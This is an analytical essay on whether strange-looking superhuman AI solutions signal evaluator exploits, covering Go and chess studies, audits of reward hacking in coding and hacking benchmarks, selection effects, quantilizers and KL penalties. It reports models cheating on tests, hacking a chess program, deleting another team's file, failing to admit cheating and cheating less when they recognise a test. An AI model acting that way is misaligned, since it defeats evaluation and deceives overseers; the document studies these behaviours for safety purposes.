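Detectors that measure distance from human or trusted behaviour would wrongly flag the best solutions if every real advance had to look strange. There is a simple argument that every real advance must. Experts in a field have spent years trying the solutions that look natural to them, so they will have found the good ones among these. A superhuman solution is better than anything they have found, so it must look unnatural.

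If this argument is sound, every genuine solution that beats the experts looks strange, so P(strange | genuine) is 1 for such solutions. The likelihood ratio P(strange | exploit) / P(strange | genuine) then cannot exceed 1, so strangeness is never evidence that a superhuman score comes from an exploit. An ordinary-looking solution with a superhuman score would have to be an exploit.

### Natural-looking solutions that experts miss

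The weak step is the claim that experts find whatever looks natural to them. Sometimes there are too many possibilities for them to do so. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts the number of possible games within the first seven moves at over 94 quadrillion. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports that by move 21, 99% of professional games have reached a sequence nobody had played before. A strong move in such a position may have a familiar shape. Deep Blue's bishop move in 1997 took a slightly deeper search to find, and it struck Kasparov as too human for a machine.

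Experts may also know two ideas without having put them together. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a position in which a chess grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural central square. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king, though the detour looks pointless. In one of the main lines, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still be better, whereas without the pawn's advance White would be lost. Players already knew how to provoke a weakness with a bishop and how to sacrifice a queen, but combining the two was probably new.

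In other cases, people stop trying an idea. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest Go players of the twentieth century, criticised an eighth move that had been gaining popularity and had a respectable win rate. Professionals stopped playing it soon afterwards. He may have been right, but they could not find out without playing the move. Shin and colleagues noticed that the quality of professionals' first ten moves seemed to rise slightly in the 1980s and then fall again. They suggest that players may have found better openings and dropped them without recognising their value.

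Recognising a good idea can also be easier than having it. One grandmaster called one of AlphaZero's plans a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". Experts can all miss an idea like this and still find it natural as soon as somebody points it out.

A weaker version of the argument survives these objections. Experts try natural-looking ideas first, so a disproportionate share of the ideas they have missed will look strange. Suppose a field has 800 good solutions that look natural and 200 that look strange. If experts have found 90% of the natural ones and 10% of the strange ones, they have missed 80 natural and 180 strange solutions. Strange solutions then make up 20% of all the good solutions but 69% of those the experts missed.

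This could mean that strangeness is no longer evidence of an exploit. If 60% of exploits in the field look strange, the likelihood ratio is 3 for a system that is equally likely to find any of the 1,000 good solutions, but about 0.9 for a system that finds only those the experts missed. These numbers are invented, and the effect would be much smaller if experts missed natural solutions almost as often as strange ones.

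### How often AlphaGo Zero chose the professional's move

Go offers a rough measure of how far superhuman play departs from human play. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. DeepMind (2017) described it as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Earlier that year Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, had lost 3–0 to a previous version. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports his conclusion that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

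*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) compared AlphaGo Zero's self-taught network with one of the same design trained to predict moves in amateur games. After three days of training, the top choice of the network trained on human games matched the professional's move in 54.3% of positions from professional games, and AlphaGo Zero's matched it in 49.0%.

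The self-taught program still played far better. It beat the human-trained one within 24 hours, and after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues suggest that it may have been learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

The difference in matching is small for such a large difference in strength. The self-taught network departed from the professionals' choices about one extra time in every 19 moves, and even the network trained on human games disagreed with them 46% of the time. A larger self-taught network, trained for 40 days, became much stronger and matched the professionals slightly more often than the smaller one did, at 51.3%. If better play had to look less human, one would expect the larger network to match them less often.

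The comparison measures only each network's first choice, before any search, and treats every mismatch alike, so it could miss a few astonishing moves among many ordinary alternatives. But it does show that a program can be superhuman without playing strangely most of the time.

### Whether capable systems converge

One explanation for so much agreement is that a game rewards the same ideas whoever plays it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues more broadly that as neural networks become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if some learn from images and others from text. If human understanding is also moving toward similar representations, very capable systems might produce solutions that people find fairly natural.

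Self-taught game programs provide a test, because they cannot have copied people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the activity inside AlphaZero's network, although the network was never trained on human games. AlphaZero also came to prefer many of the same opening moves as people, in roughly the same proportions.

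Human play has moved towards the programs as well. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a replay of 300 years of Go games, in which human agreement with a program like AlphaGo Zero was already growing before anyone could learn from one. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* examined the first two moves of 118,348 human games played between 1600 and 2024. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace soon fell back to its level before AlphaGo. The main families of openings are still those that people established during the twentieth century, so Ke Jie's verdict was too harsh, at least for the opening.

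But people have studied openings for centuries, so agreement may be greater there than in the rest of the game. Schut and colleagues also point out that a network may contain a concept that doesn't affect its choice of moves.

A more serious objection is that machines may converge with each other but not with people. Go programs, for example, developed the same weakness in handling large rings of stones. Agreement between similar systems is therefore weak evidence that a strange solution is genuine.

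### Professional Go players after AlphaGo

People can also get used to strange solutions by learning from them. Shin and colleagues studied 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, they used KataGo to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move KataGo would have chosen. They subtracted the difference in percentage points from 100, so a move 3 points worse than KataGo's choice scored 97. They also identified the *novel move* in each game, the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game.

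The quality of human Go play changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory in 2016, then rose sharply, and novel moves began to occur earlier in the game. Before superhuman programs, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower on average than other moves. Afterwards the difference shrank by 0.52 points, to about 0.09, so novelty went from being weak evidence that a move was bad to being almost no evidence.

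The study's title credits novelty with improving human decisions, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. Other moves also improved, by 0.60 points, and each game has only one novel move by this definition, so novel moves can directly account for only a small part of the overall improvement.

The players had learned more than a list of recommended moves. About 40% of the moves in the data matched KataGo's choice, and the other moves also got better after 2016. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that helps show the programs caused the improvement. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

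Some of the measured improvement may still be an illusion, because players who train with programs like KataGo will tend to choose moves that KataGo rates highly, including any that it overrates.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested directly whether top chess players could learn ideas that only a machine had used. They first had to find such ideas inside AlphaZero without knowing what they were looking for. AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers, z. For a given position, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a line that it had considered and rejected, and calculated a list of weights, v, that solves

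$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T.$$

The vector z⁺ₜ represents the position t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ represents the position at the same point in the rejected line. The weighted sum v · z is therefore never lower in the preferred line, as we would expect if it measured something AlphaZero was trying to increase. Minimizing ‖v‖₁, the total size of the weights, sets most of them to zero, which makes v more likely to capture a single idea.

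The grandmasters did not see most of the candidate ideas. The researchers kept only ideas that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero did not know but could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because human games seemed to express them as well as AlphaZero's games did.

Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the ideas. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, without any explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

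| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the version of the study published in 2025, reports that the grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. On one idea, which involved playing for space while behind in material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before studying but rejected it in a later puzzle.

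This is encouraging but limited evidence that people can learn such ideas. Only four players took part, and no comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines. The players may simply have learned to look for counterintuitive moves, although people at this level do that anyway. But they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they had learned.

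### Strange at first sight, or strange after study

The experiment suggests that a solution may stop looking strange once it has been explained and studied. The grandmaster who had missed AlphaZero's bishop detour called it "clever" after seeing the line. Move 37 is a likely choice for a recent KataGo network. A team at Anthropic cut Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis by more than 99% in five days. AlphaGo's play would have been totally alien to players of the feudal era, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, but modern professionals use much of it every day.

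People sometimes understand a solution but would not choose it themselves. AlphaZero's training did not reward quick wins, so it sometimes follows a slow strategic plan where a grandmaster would simplify the position and finish the game. Simplifying makes sense for a player who gets tired and may blunder. AlphaZero's choice looks odd because it does not have those limits, and it need not reflect a deeper idea.

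Exploits also stop seeming strange once someone explains them. The flipped Lego brick makes complete sense to anyone who knows how the reward was defined. An explanation therefore establishes that a solution is genuine only if it shows how the solution achieves the intended goal, not just how it gets a high score.

Superhuman solutions often look strange at first, but the evidence does not support the claim that they must. In fields where experts have already tried most natural-looking ideas, so many genuine solutions may look strange at first that strangeness is poor evidence of an exploit. The evidence gives even less support to the claim that superhuman solutions must still look strange after study.

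Some superhuman solutions may have to look strange, though. The grandmasters saw only ideas that a weaker program had been able to learn, so the experiment didn't test ideas that are harder to teach. Many of the rejected candidates may have been familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, but some may have been valuable and very hard to grasp. Thompson's circuit is another possible example, since researchers have only tentative explanations of how its unconnected cells affected the output.

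Logic gives a further reason to expect such solutions. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general test can determine whether a statement is provable. If a computer could calculate a maximum length for a statement's shortest proof from the length of the statement, it could perform that test by trying every proof up to the maximum. No such calculation is therefore possible, and some fairly short theorems must have no proof that a person could read in a lifetime. Even a proof that long might have an outline that people could follow, so its length would not show that it was beyond explanation. Nobody has identified an AI solution that will always resist explanation, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because people might later explain what they cannot explain now.

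## What prior probability of an exploit is reasonable

If strangeness is weak evidence, the probability that a strange solution is an exploit stays close to the prior. That prior depends on the faults in the evaluator, what the model does when it finds one, and the optimisation pressure.

People often quote the rate at which a model cheats, but the prior is the share of exploits among solutions that score well. Take a model that gets a high score through an exploit in 2% of its attempts at any task. If it also solves 78% of easy tasks honestly, 2 of every 80 high scores are exploits, or 2.5%. If it solves only 2% of very hard tasks honestly, half of its high scores there are exploits, although it cheats no more often than before. In symbols,

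$$\text{prior} = \frac{e}{e+g},$$

where e is the chance that an attempt scores well through an exploit and g is the chance that it scores well because it is genuine.

Real models may also cheat more when they have no real hope of succeeding honestly. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites a Palisade Research test in which OpenAI's o3 model, outmatched at chess, hacked the game's software in 88% of runs.

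In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini altered coding tasks so that a model could pass only by violating the instructions, so g is zero. The prior probability that a pass is an exploit is therefore 100%, and nobody has to judge whether a pass was genuine. Stricter instructions in the prompt cut the passing rate from over 85% to as little as 1%, but these rates do not carry over to solvable tasks.

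Record-breaking solutions come from tasks on which honest success has been rare, which is a good reason to give them a higher prior probability of being exploits. This reason weakens as models improve, because g rises.

### An audit of 22 models

Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode tested 22 AI models on 23 challenges from the benchmark Cybench. In each challenge, a model has to find a hidden string by exploiting a weakness in a program or a cipher. The models could search the web, where people had published solutions. Every model attempted every challenge under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. The team left out 23 of these because one model had stopped almost immediately.

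A language model checked the record of each run for cheating, and a simple program searched the same records for telltale patterns. When the two disagreed, the language model checked again, and a person settled the remaining cases.

When the instructions did not mention cheating, 210 of 506 runs passed, and 78 of those passes (37.1%) showed signs of cheating. Most of the cheating was searching for published solutions. Telling the models to solve the challenges legitimately reduced the share to 14.7%, and threatening them with automatic failure reduced it to 5.9%.

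The first set of instructions did not forbid web searches, so it is debatable whether they were cheating. The searches are exploits if the goal is to measure hacking skill, because copying an answer doesn't demonstrate any, though someone who only wanted the string would have no reason to object.

Earlier audits of Cybench had found far less. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI, found cheating in about 0.3% of its logs, and Stein, Brown and colleagues found it in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%. Several differences make these figures hard to compare with 37.1%:

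- CAISI's figure is a share of all logs, including failures. Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes were 15.4% of all 506 runs.
- Kouremetis and colleagues flagged any search that named the challenge or its competition, even if the model found nothing useful. Stein and colleagues counted runs that a model had solved by finding a published solution or overwriting tests. Some of Dreadnode's 78 passes may therefore have been honest solutions by models that had searched in vain.
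- The earlier evaluators may have discouraged cheating by default. Dreadnode's figure under its strictest instructions, 5.9%, is not far from 3.4%.
- The audits also covered different models, and Dreadnode used only challenges of medium difficulty.

Kouremetis and colleagues mention another difference, that they counted failed attempts to cheat. This cannot explain the gap between 37.1% and 3.4%, because both figures cover only successful runs.

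Models that cheated were not necessarily incapable of the task. Under the first set of instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges and showed signs of cheating on 11 of them. When the team told it to work legitimately, it passed 20 and cheated on none. GPT-5.4 cheated in 8 of its 10 passes under the first set, and GPT-5.5 in 4 of its 19. Each model attempted each challenge only once per set of instructions, and the team warns that differences of four challenges or fewer may be chance.

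### Rates from other audits

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking tasks set by the institute. An automated monitor looked for actions that broke the rules or went outside the task's scope, whether or not they succeeded. The Decoder gives the results for five models, with 475 runs each. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) compares general software tasks with tasks in AI research engineering. Datacurve's DeepSWE project examined successful runs by Claude Opus models on a software benchmark. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated in 25 scenarios.

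| Audit | Tasks | Runs counted | Share with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Hacking | All | About 0.3% |
| Stein and colleagues | Hacking | Successful | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, cheating not mentioned | Hacking | Successful | 37.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, strictest instructions | Hacking | Successful | 5.9% |
| AISI | Hacking | All | 7.8% to 14.1%, depending on the model |
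| METR | General software | All | 0.7% |
| METR | Research engineering | All | Over 30% |
| DeepSWE | Software repair | Successful | 18% to 25% |
| Gray Swan | Ordinary work by AI agents | All | 0.8% to 62.8%, depending on the model |

Only the rows for successful runs estimate the prior directly. The share of exploits among all runs may be too low, because the total includes honest failures, or too high, because it counts failed attempts to cheat.

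METR's two rates show how much cheating depends on the evaluator. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on the research tasks as on the others, perhaps because the models could see how the scoring worked, and on one task it happened in every run. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* quotes an earlier METR estimate that o3 cheated in 1% to 2% of attempts across both kinds of task. An engineer who used that average as a prior would greatly underestimate cheating on the research tasks.

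Most evaluators of this kind have serious faults. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to audit ten well-known benchmarks and found that an agent could get near-perfect scores on most of them without solving a single task. This shows what a determined attacker can do, but it is weak evidence of how often a model cheats without being asked to.

AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating among the models it tested, and suspects that the details of training matter more. The post on o3 argues that reinforcement learning makes cheating more likely because it rewards persistence and unusual methods, and also rewards cheating whenever the training tasks have loopholes.

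Instructions usually lower the rate of exploits, but not always. In one comparison in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked the model to use the intended methods.

Teammates can also change how often an agent cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 AI agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. So if ten agents on a team submit the same odd solution, their agreement is poor evidence that it is genuine, because nine may have copied it.

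### Whether the newest models cheat less

Cheating rates vary widely between models, even those of similar age. Gray Swan reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models, which are about as new, cheated more often, with Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% for the older Claude Opus 5. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%.

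Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes harmful ways of finishing a job as well as tricks that fool a scorer. In one example, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was using. The estimates are also imprecise, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

A low exploit rate on a test may not carry over to real work if the model detects the test. In a quick experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs on a task designed to encourage one. The rate fell to 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

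The author calls these results very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment. On a broader set of tempting tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan had found no difference between them. So even for a particular model, the prior should come from tasks like the one at hand. If the only rate comes from an obvious test, it is safer to treat that rate as a minimum.

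### Why the highest score deserves extra suspicion

Most of these audits looked at each run separately, but engineers often generate many candidates and keep only the best, which makes an exploit more likely.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe a milder form of the problem that involves no cheating. When someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate will tend to be too high, even if the estimates are right on average, because overestimated options are more likely to be picked. If three designs are each truly worth 100 points and the estimates have a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 points, the highest estimate will be about 108 on average. With ten such designs it will be about 115, although the chosen design will still be worth 100.

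Exploits make this much worse because their scoring errors can be enormous. Suppose 1 in 100 candidates is an exploit and every exploit outscores every genuine solution. A single candidate then has a 1% chance of being an exploit, but the best of 10 has a 9.6% chance, the best of 100 has a 63% chance, and the best of 1,000 is almost certainly one. The chance rises only because more candidates are tested, since the model's rate of producing exploits and the evaluator's fault stay the same. This is how a few broken GPU programs came to dominate Sakana's headline results.

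The effect disappears if exploits score no higher than genuine solutions, and the best of 1,000 then still has a 1% chance of being an exploit. Selection is therefore most dangerous when the score has no ceiling, as with speed, and much less dangerous when every passing solution gets the same score, as with a proof checker. A proof checker is still at risk if a search keeps submitting proofs until one passes.

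Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate towards what was expected beforehand, and adjusting less reliable estimates more. This works well for ordinary errors. But if a score is either accurate or meaningless, a partly adjusted score fits neither case, so someone has to find out which it is.

Data analysts have a rule of thumb for such cases, Twyman's law, which holds that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. They attribute it to the British audience researcher Tony Twyman. Kohavi, Tang and Xu apply it to website experiments in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020), because a huge apparent improvement often turns out to be a mistake in recording or processing the data.

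METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example from AI. METR measures a model's time horizon, meaning how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. R&D World reports that the model's horizon was more than 270 hours if METR counted cheating as success, but 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, as it usually does. Excluding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable. According to METR (2026), it detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

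Whether striking figures are usually wrong, as in Twyman's law, depends on how common real surprises are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 figures contain an error, and 10 of those 20 look striking, as do 5 of the 980 correct figures. Two-thirds of the striking figures are then wrong. If real surprises were ten times as common, 50 correct figures would look striking, and only one in six striking figures would be wrong.

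### Rough starting points

These audits and calculations suggest some rough priors. They are judgments, since no audit has measured these exact situations.

A prior well below 1% is reasonable for a proof that several independent checkers have accepted, provided the statement it proves has been vetted. A prior of 1% to 5% seems fair for a recent model with a good record, working under clear instructions on a task whose answers it cannot access. If an agent can find published answers or see how its work is scored, 10% to 40% is more realistic. The prior may well exceed 50% for a record-breaking solution chosen from thousands of candidates by an evaluator with known loopholes.

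Unreadable solutions do not need a separate prior, because the likelihood ratio already accounts for how they look.

### How much strangeness changes the answer

If, for illustration, 60% of exploits and 50% of genuine solutions look strange, the likelihood ratio is 60/50 = 1.2. By Bayes' rule, a strange-looking solution then raises a prior of 10% to about 12%, and a prior of 37%, like the one from Dreadnode's first set of instructions, to about 41%.

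The next table gives the probability of an exploit for other priors and ratios. The 0.8 column also applies to ordinary-looking solutions in this example, because 40% of exploits and 50% of genuine solutions look ordinary.

| Prior | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.2 | Ratio 3 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 9.2% | 50% |
| 3% | 2.4% | 3.6% | 8.5% | 24% | 76% |
| 10% | 8.2% | 12% | 25% | 53% | 92% |
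| 37% | 32% | 41% | 64% | 85% | 98% |
| 60% | 55% | 64% | 82% | 94% | 99% |

With a ratio of 1.2, the choice of prior matters far more than the solution's appearance. An ordinary-looking solution from a setting with a 37% prior is much more likely to be an exploit than a strange one from a setting with a 10% prior. Strangeness starts to matter at a ratio of about 3, but even a ratio of 10 leaves the probability of an exploit below 10% when the prior is 1%.

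### Why the ratio falls as genuine solutions get stranger

Exploits cannot look strange more than 100% of the time, so

$$\text{likelihood ratio} \le \frac{1}{P(\text{strange} \mid \text{genuine})}.$$

The likelihood ratio for strangeness is the share of exploits that look strange divided by the share of genuine solutions that do. If 10% of genuine solutions look strange, the ratio can be as high as 10. If 50% do, it cannot exceed 2, and if 80% do, it cannot exceed 1.25. As systems move beyond what experts have tried, more of their good solutions are likely to look strange, and strangeness loses most of its value as a warning. If 60% of exploits look strange in all three cases, the ratio falls from 6 to 1.2 and then to 0.75. At 0.75, strangeness is slight evidence that a solution is genuine.

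Exploits may also start to look more normal. Developers tend to remove the kinds of cheating they notice, and it is an open question whether this teaches models to cheat less or only in ways that are harder to see. If the remaining exploits look ordinary, the ratio will fall further.

Judging strangeness against a better reference can raise the ratio again. Move 37 was strange only by human standards. A solution that is strange by the standards of both people and other strong systems gives more reason to suspect a fault, but this comparison fails when all the systems use the same exploit.

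A very high score can remain strong evidence of an exploit if it appears to break a limit set by the task itself, such as a chip's maximum speed. Suppose 30% of exploits appear to break such a limit, and 1% of genuine solutions do because somebody calculated the limit wrongly. The likelihood ratio is then 30, which raises a prior of 10% to 77%. A score that only beats the human record is much weaker evidence, because stronger systems will increasingly beat human records without exploiting the evaluator.

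The likelihood ratio for contact with the grader can also stay large, because honest work rarely requires such contact, however advanced the method. If 40% of exploits and 0.5% of genuine solutions involve it, the ratio is 80, and contact raises a 3% prior probability of an exploit to 71%.

The absence of contact is much less informative. The model cheated in 167 of Dreadnode's runs without a warning against cheating, but it looked for answers in the testing environment in only 15 of those. If the same proportion holds for successful runs, finding no such contact lowers a prior of 37% only to about 35%.

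### The case for a strong presumption

The best argument for presuming that a strange solution is an exploit holds even if exploits look no stranger than genuine solutions. A strange design may have nothing in its favour except its score. When a design is familiar, engineers have already used similar ones in hot rooms, on cheap components and with careless users, so they also have evidence from conditions that the evaluator leaves out. Thompson's evaluator, for example, left out extremes of temperature, and Urania's left out thermal noise.

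Expert review can make this difference larger. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 high-scoring solutions are exploits, and that 60% of the exploits and 50% of the genuine solutions look strange. Experts review all 1,000 and reject no genuine solutions. They catch three-quarters of the ordinary-looking exploits, because they understand them, but only a quarter of the strange ones. The solutions that pass include 45 exploits among 495 strange solutions (9%) and 10 exploits among 460 ordinary ones (2%). After review, a strange solution is about four times as likely to be an exploit as an ordinary one, up from 1.4 times before.

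Asking a model whether it cheated does not solve the problem, since models in AISI's tests did not reliably admit to cheating. They described it as wrong less than half the time. When a mistake could destroy a satellite or harm a patient, it seems reasonable to require supporters of a strange solution to show that it works.

### The case against one

A company with a strong presumption against strange solutions would reject many good ones. If it rejected every strange solution among the same 1,000 without examining it, it would avoid 60 exploits but lose 450 genuine solutions. It would also accept 40 exploits that looked ordinary, so 8% of the solutions it accepted would be exploits, compared with 10% if it had accepted everything. The lost solutions would probably include many of the most valuable ones, because the good ideas that experts have missed are disproportionately strange.

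The policy is justified only if accepting an exploit is between about 7.5 and 11 times as bad as losing a genuine solution, because only then does strangeness change the decision. If it is nine times as bad, the company should reject anything with more than a 10% chance of being an exploit, so it would reject the strange solutions, at 12%, and accept the ordinary ones, at 8%. If it is 20 times as bad, the company should reject both kinds, and if it is three times as bad, it should accept both.

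The example about review also depends on experts catching ordinary-looking exploits more easily than strange ones. They may catch strange ones more easily if they examine strange code line by line but skim code that looks normal, such as the GPU kernel with the constant output.

The argument about missing history is harder to answer. It justifies a presumption against building on an untested design when failure would be expensive, but that presumption should end once someone has done the missing tests, as engineers did for NASA's evolved antenna. An ordinary-looking solution from a model that often cheats also needs testing.

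## Whether training should penalise strange solutions

Besides accepting or rejecting finished solutions, developers can train a system to avoid strange ones or limit how often it may choose them.

Penalising strange solutions can make sense even if strangeness is no evidence of an exploit. Suppose a company's system exploits its evaluator in 10% of its strange high-scoring solutions and 10% of its ordinary-looking ones. An ordinary-looking exploit costs the company £10,000, because its engineers have seen such failures before and can contain them, while a strange one costs £10 million. The expected loss is £1,000 for each ordinary solution and £1 million for each strange one, so the company should allow strange solutions only if they bring very large benefits.

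This argument is much weaker when people can test a solution before using it, as NASA's engineers did with their evolved antenna. But an AI agent that trades shares or runs a hospital's computers acts immediately, so its first strange action may cause harm before anyone can check it.

### Quantilizers

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises a proposal by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor for systems that choose good actions without always choosing the highest-scoring one. A *quantilizer* starts from a reference distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. If q is 0.1, it picks from the top 10%. If q is 1, it imitates the reference distribution, and as q shrinks it comes closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action.

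No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes this as

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q},$$

where D(a) is the reference's probability of taking action a and Q(a) is the quantilizer's. Multiplying both sides by the harm that each action does, and adding up over all actions, shows that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the reference's. Designers do not need to know which actions are harmful, or whether harmful actions tend to look strange.

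The limit applies to good actions too. A move that people make once in 10,000 times, like Move 37, has a D(a) of 0.0001. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer makes that move at most 1% of the time, even if it is by far the best available. To make it every time, q has to be 0.0001, which raises the limit on expected harm to 10,000 times the reference's expected harm.

A limit that loose may still be useful if the reference is very safe. If people in the same position cause one disaster in a billion decisions, the quantilizer causes at most one in 100,000. But if people cause one in 10,000, the limit would allow the quantilizer to cause a disaster with every decision.

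The limits also multiply when a quantilizer makes several separate choices. With q = 0.01 at each of three steps, a particular three-step plan can become a million times as likely as it was under the reference. This may partly explain MIRI's observation that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a simple way to approximate a quantilizer. A model that imitates people generates several answers, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. With ten answers, no answer can become more than ten times as likely as it was under the model alone. The imitation is a weakness, because the model may imitate somebody who is less trustworthy than they believe. In a comment exchange on Forethought's newsletter, one participant says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

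Carey compared quantilizers with imitation and with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, each with a faulty score. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but its score measured how far it leaned. The reinforcement-learning agent leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning at the real goal on all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better at hopping than plain imitation of human players, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks.

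The theoretical guarantee covered only one of the three tasks, a pinball game, and quantilizers did best on a different task. The guarantee can fail when human behaviour has large benefits that the score omits. For example, people's careful habits may make up for their risky ones, and a quantilizer that selects by score could keep the risky habits and lose the careful ones.

### The KL penalty

Developers of language models often use a softer restriction. They start with a base model, which has usually learned by imitating human text, and train it to maximise

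$$\mathbb{E}[U(\pi)] - \beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0), \qquad D_{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Here U is the reward, π is the model in training, π₀ is the base model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Wang and colleagues' 2026 survey of reward hacking still gives this as the standard objective for training on human preferences.

If the base model makes a move once in 10,000 times and the trained model always makes it, the KL divergence is ln(10,000), or about 9.2 nats. If the trained model makes the move only 1% of the time, the divergence is about 0.04 nats.

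*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the base model's probability for each response by an exponential function of its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Unlike a quantilizer, the penalty doesn't cap any response's probability.

Under this rule, the trained model makes the 1-in-10,000 move half the time if the move's reward is 9.2β higher than that of the alternatives. A high enough reward can therefore make any response likely, whether it is a brilliant move or an exploit, provided the base model gives it some probability.

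KL divergence is also an imprecise measure of strangeness. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that it is not directly connected to how dangerous an action is, how hard it is to supervise or how surprising people would find it. A chatbot that switched from American to British spelling would harmlessly add to its divergence in almost every paragraph.

### Rare but enormous errors

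*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of a response's true value and an error. It proves that whether the KL penalty works depends on how quickly larger errors become rarer. The probability of an error falls at least exponentially with its size if errors are *light-tailed*, such as those on a bell curve, but more slowly if they are *heavy-tailed*, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligible.

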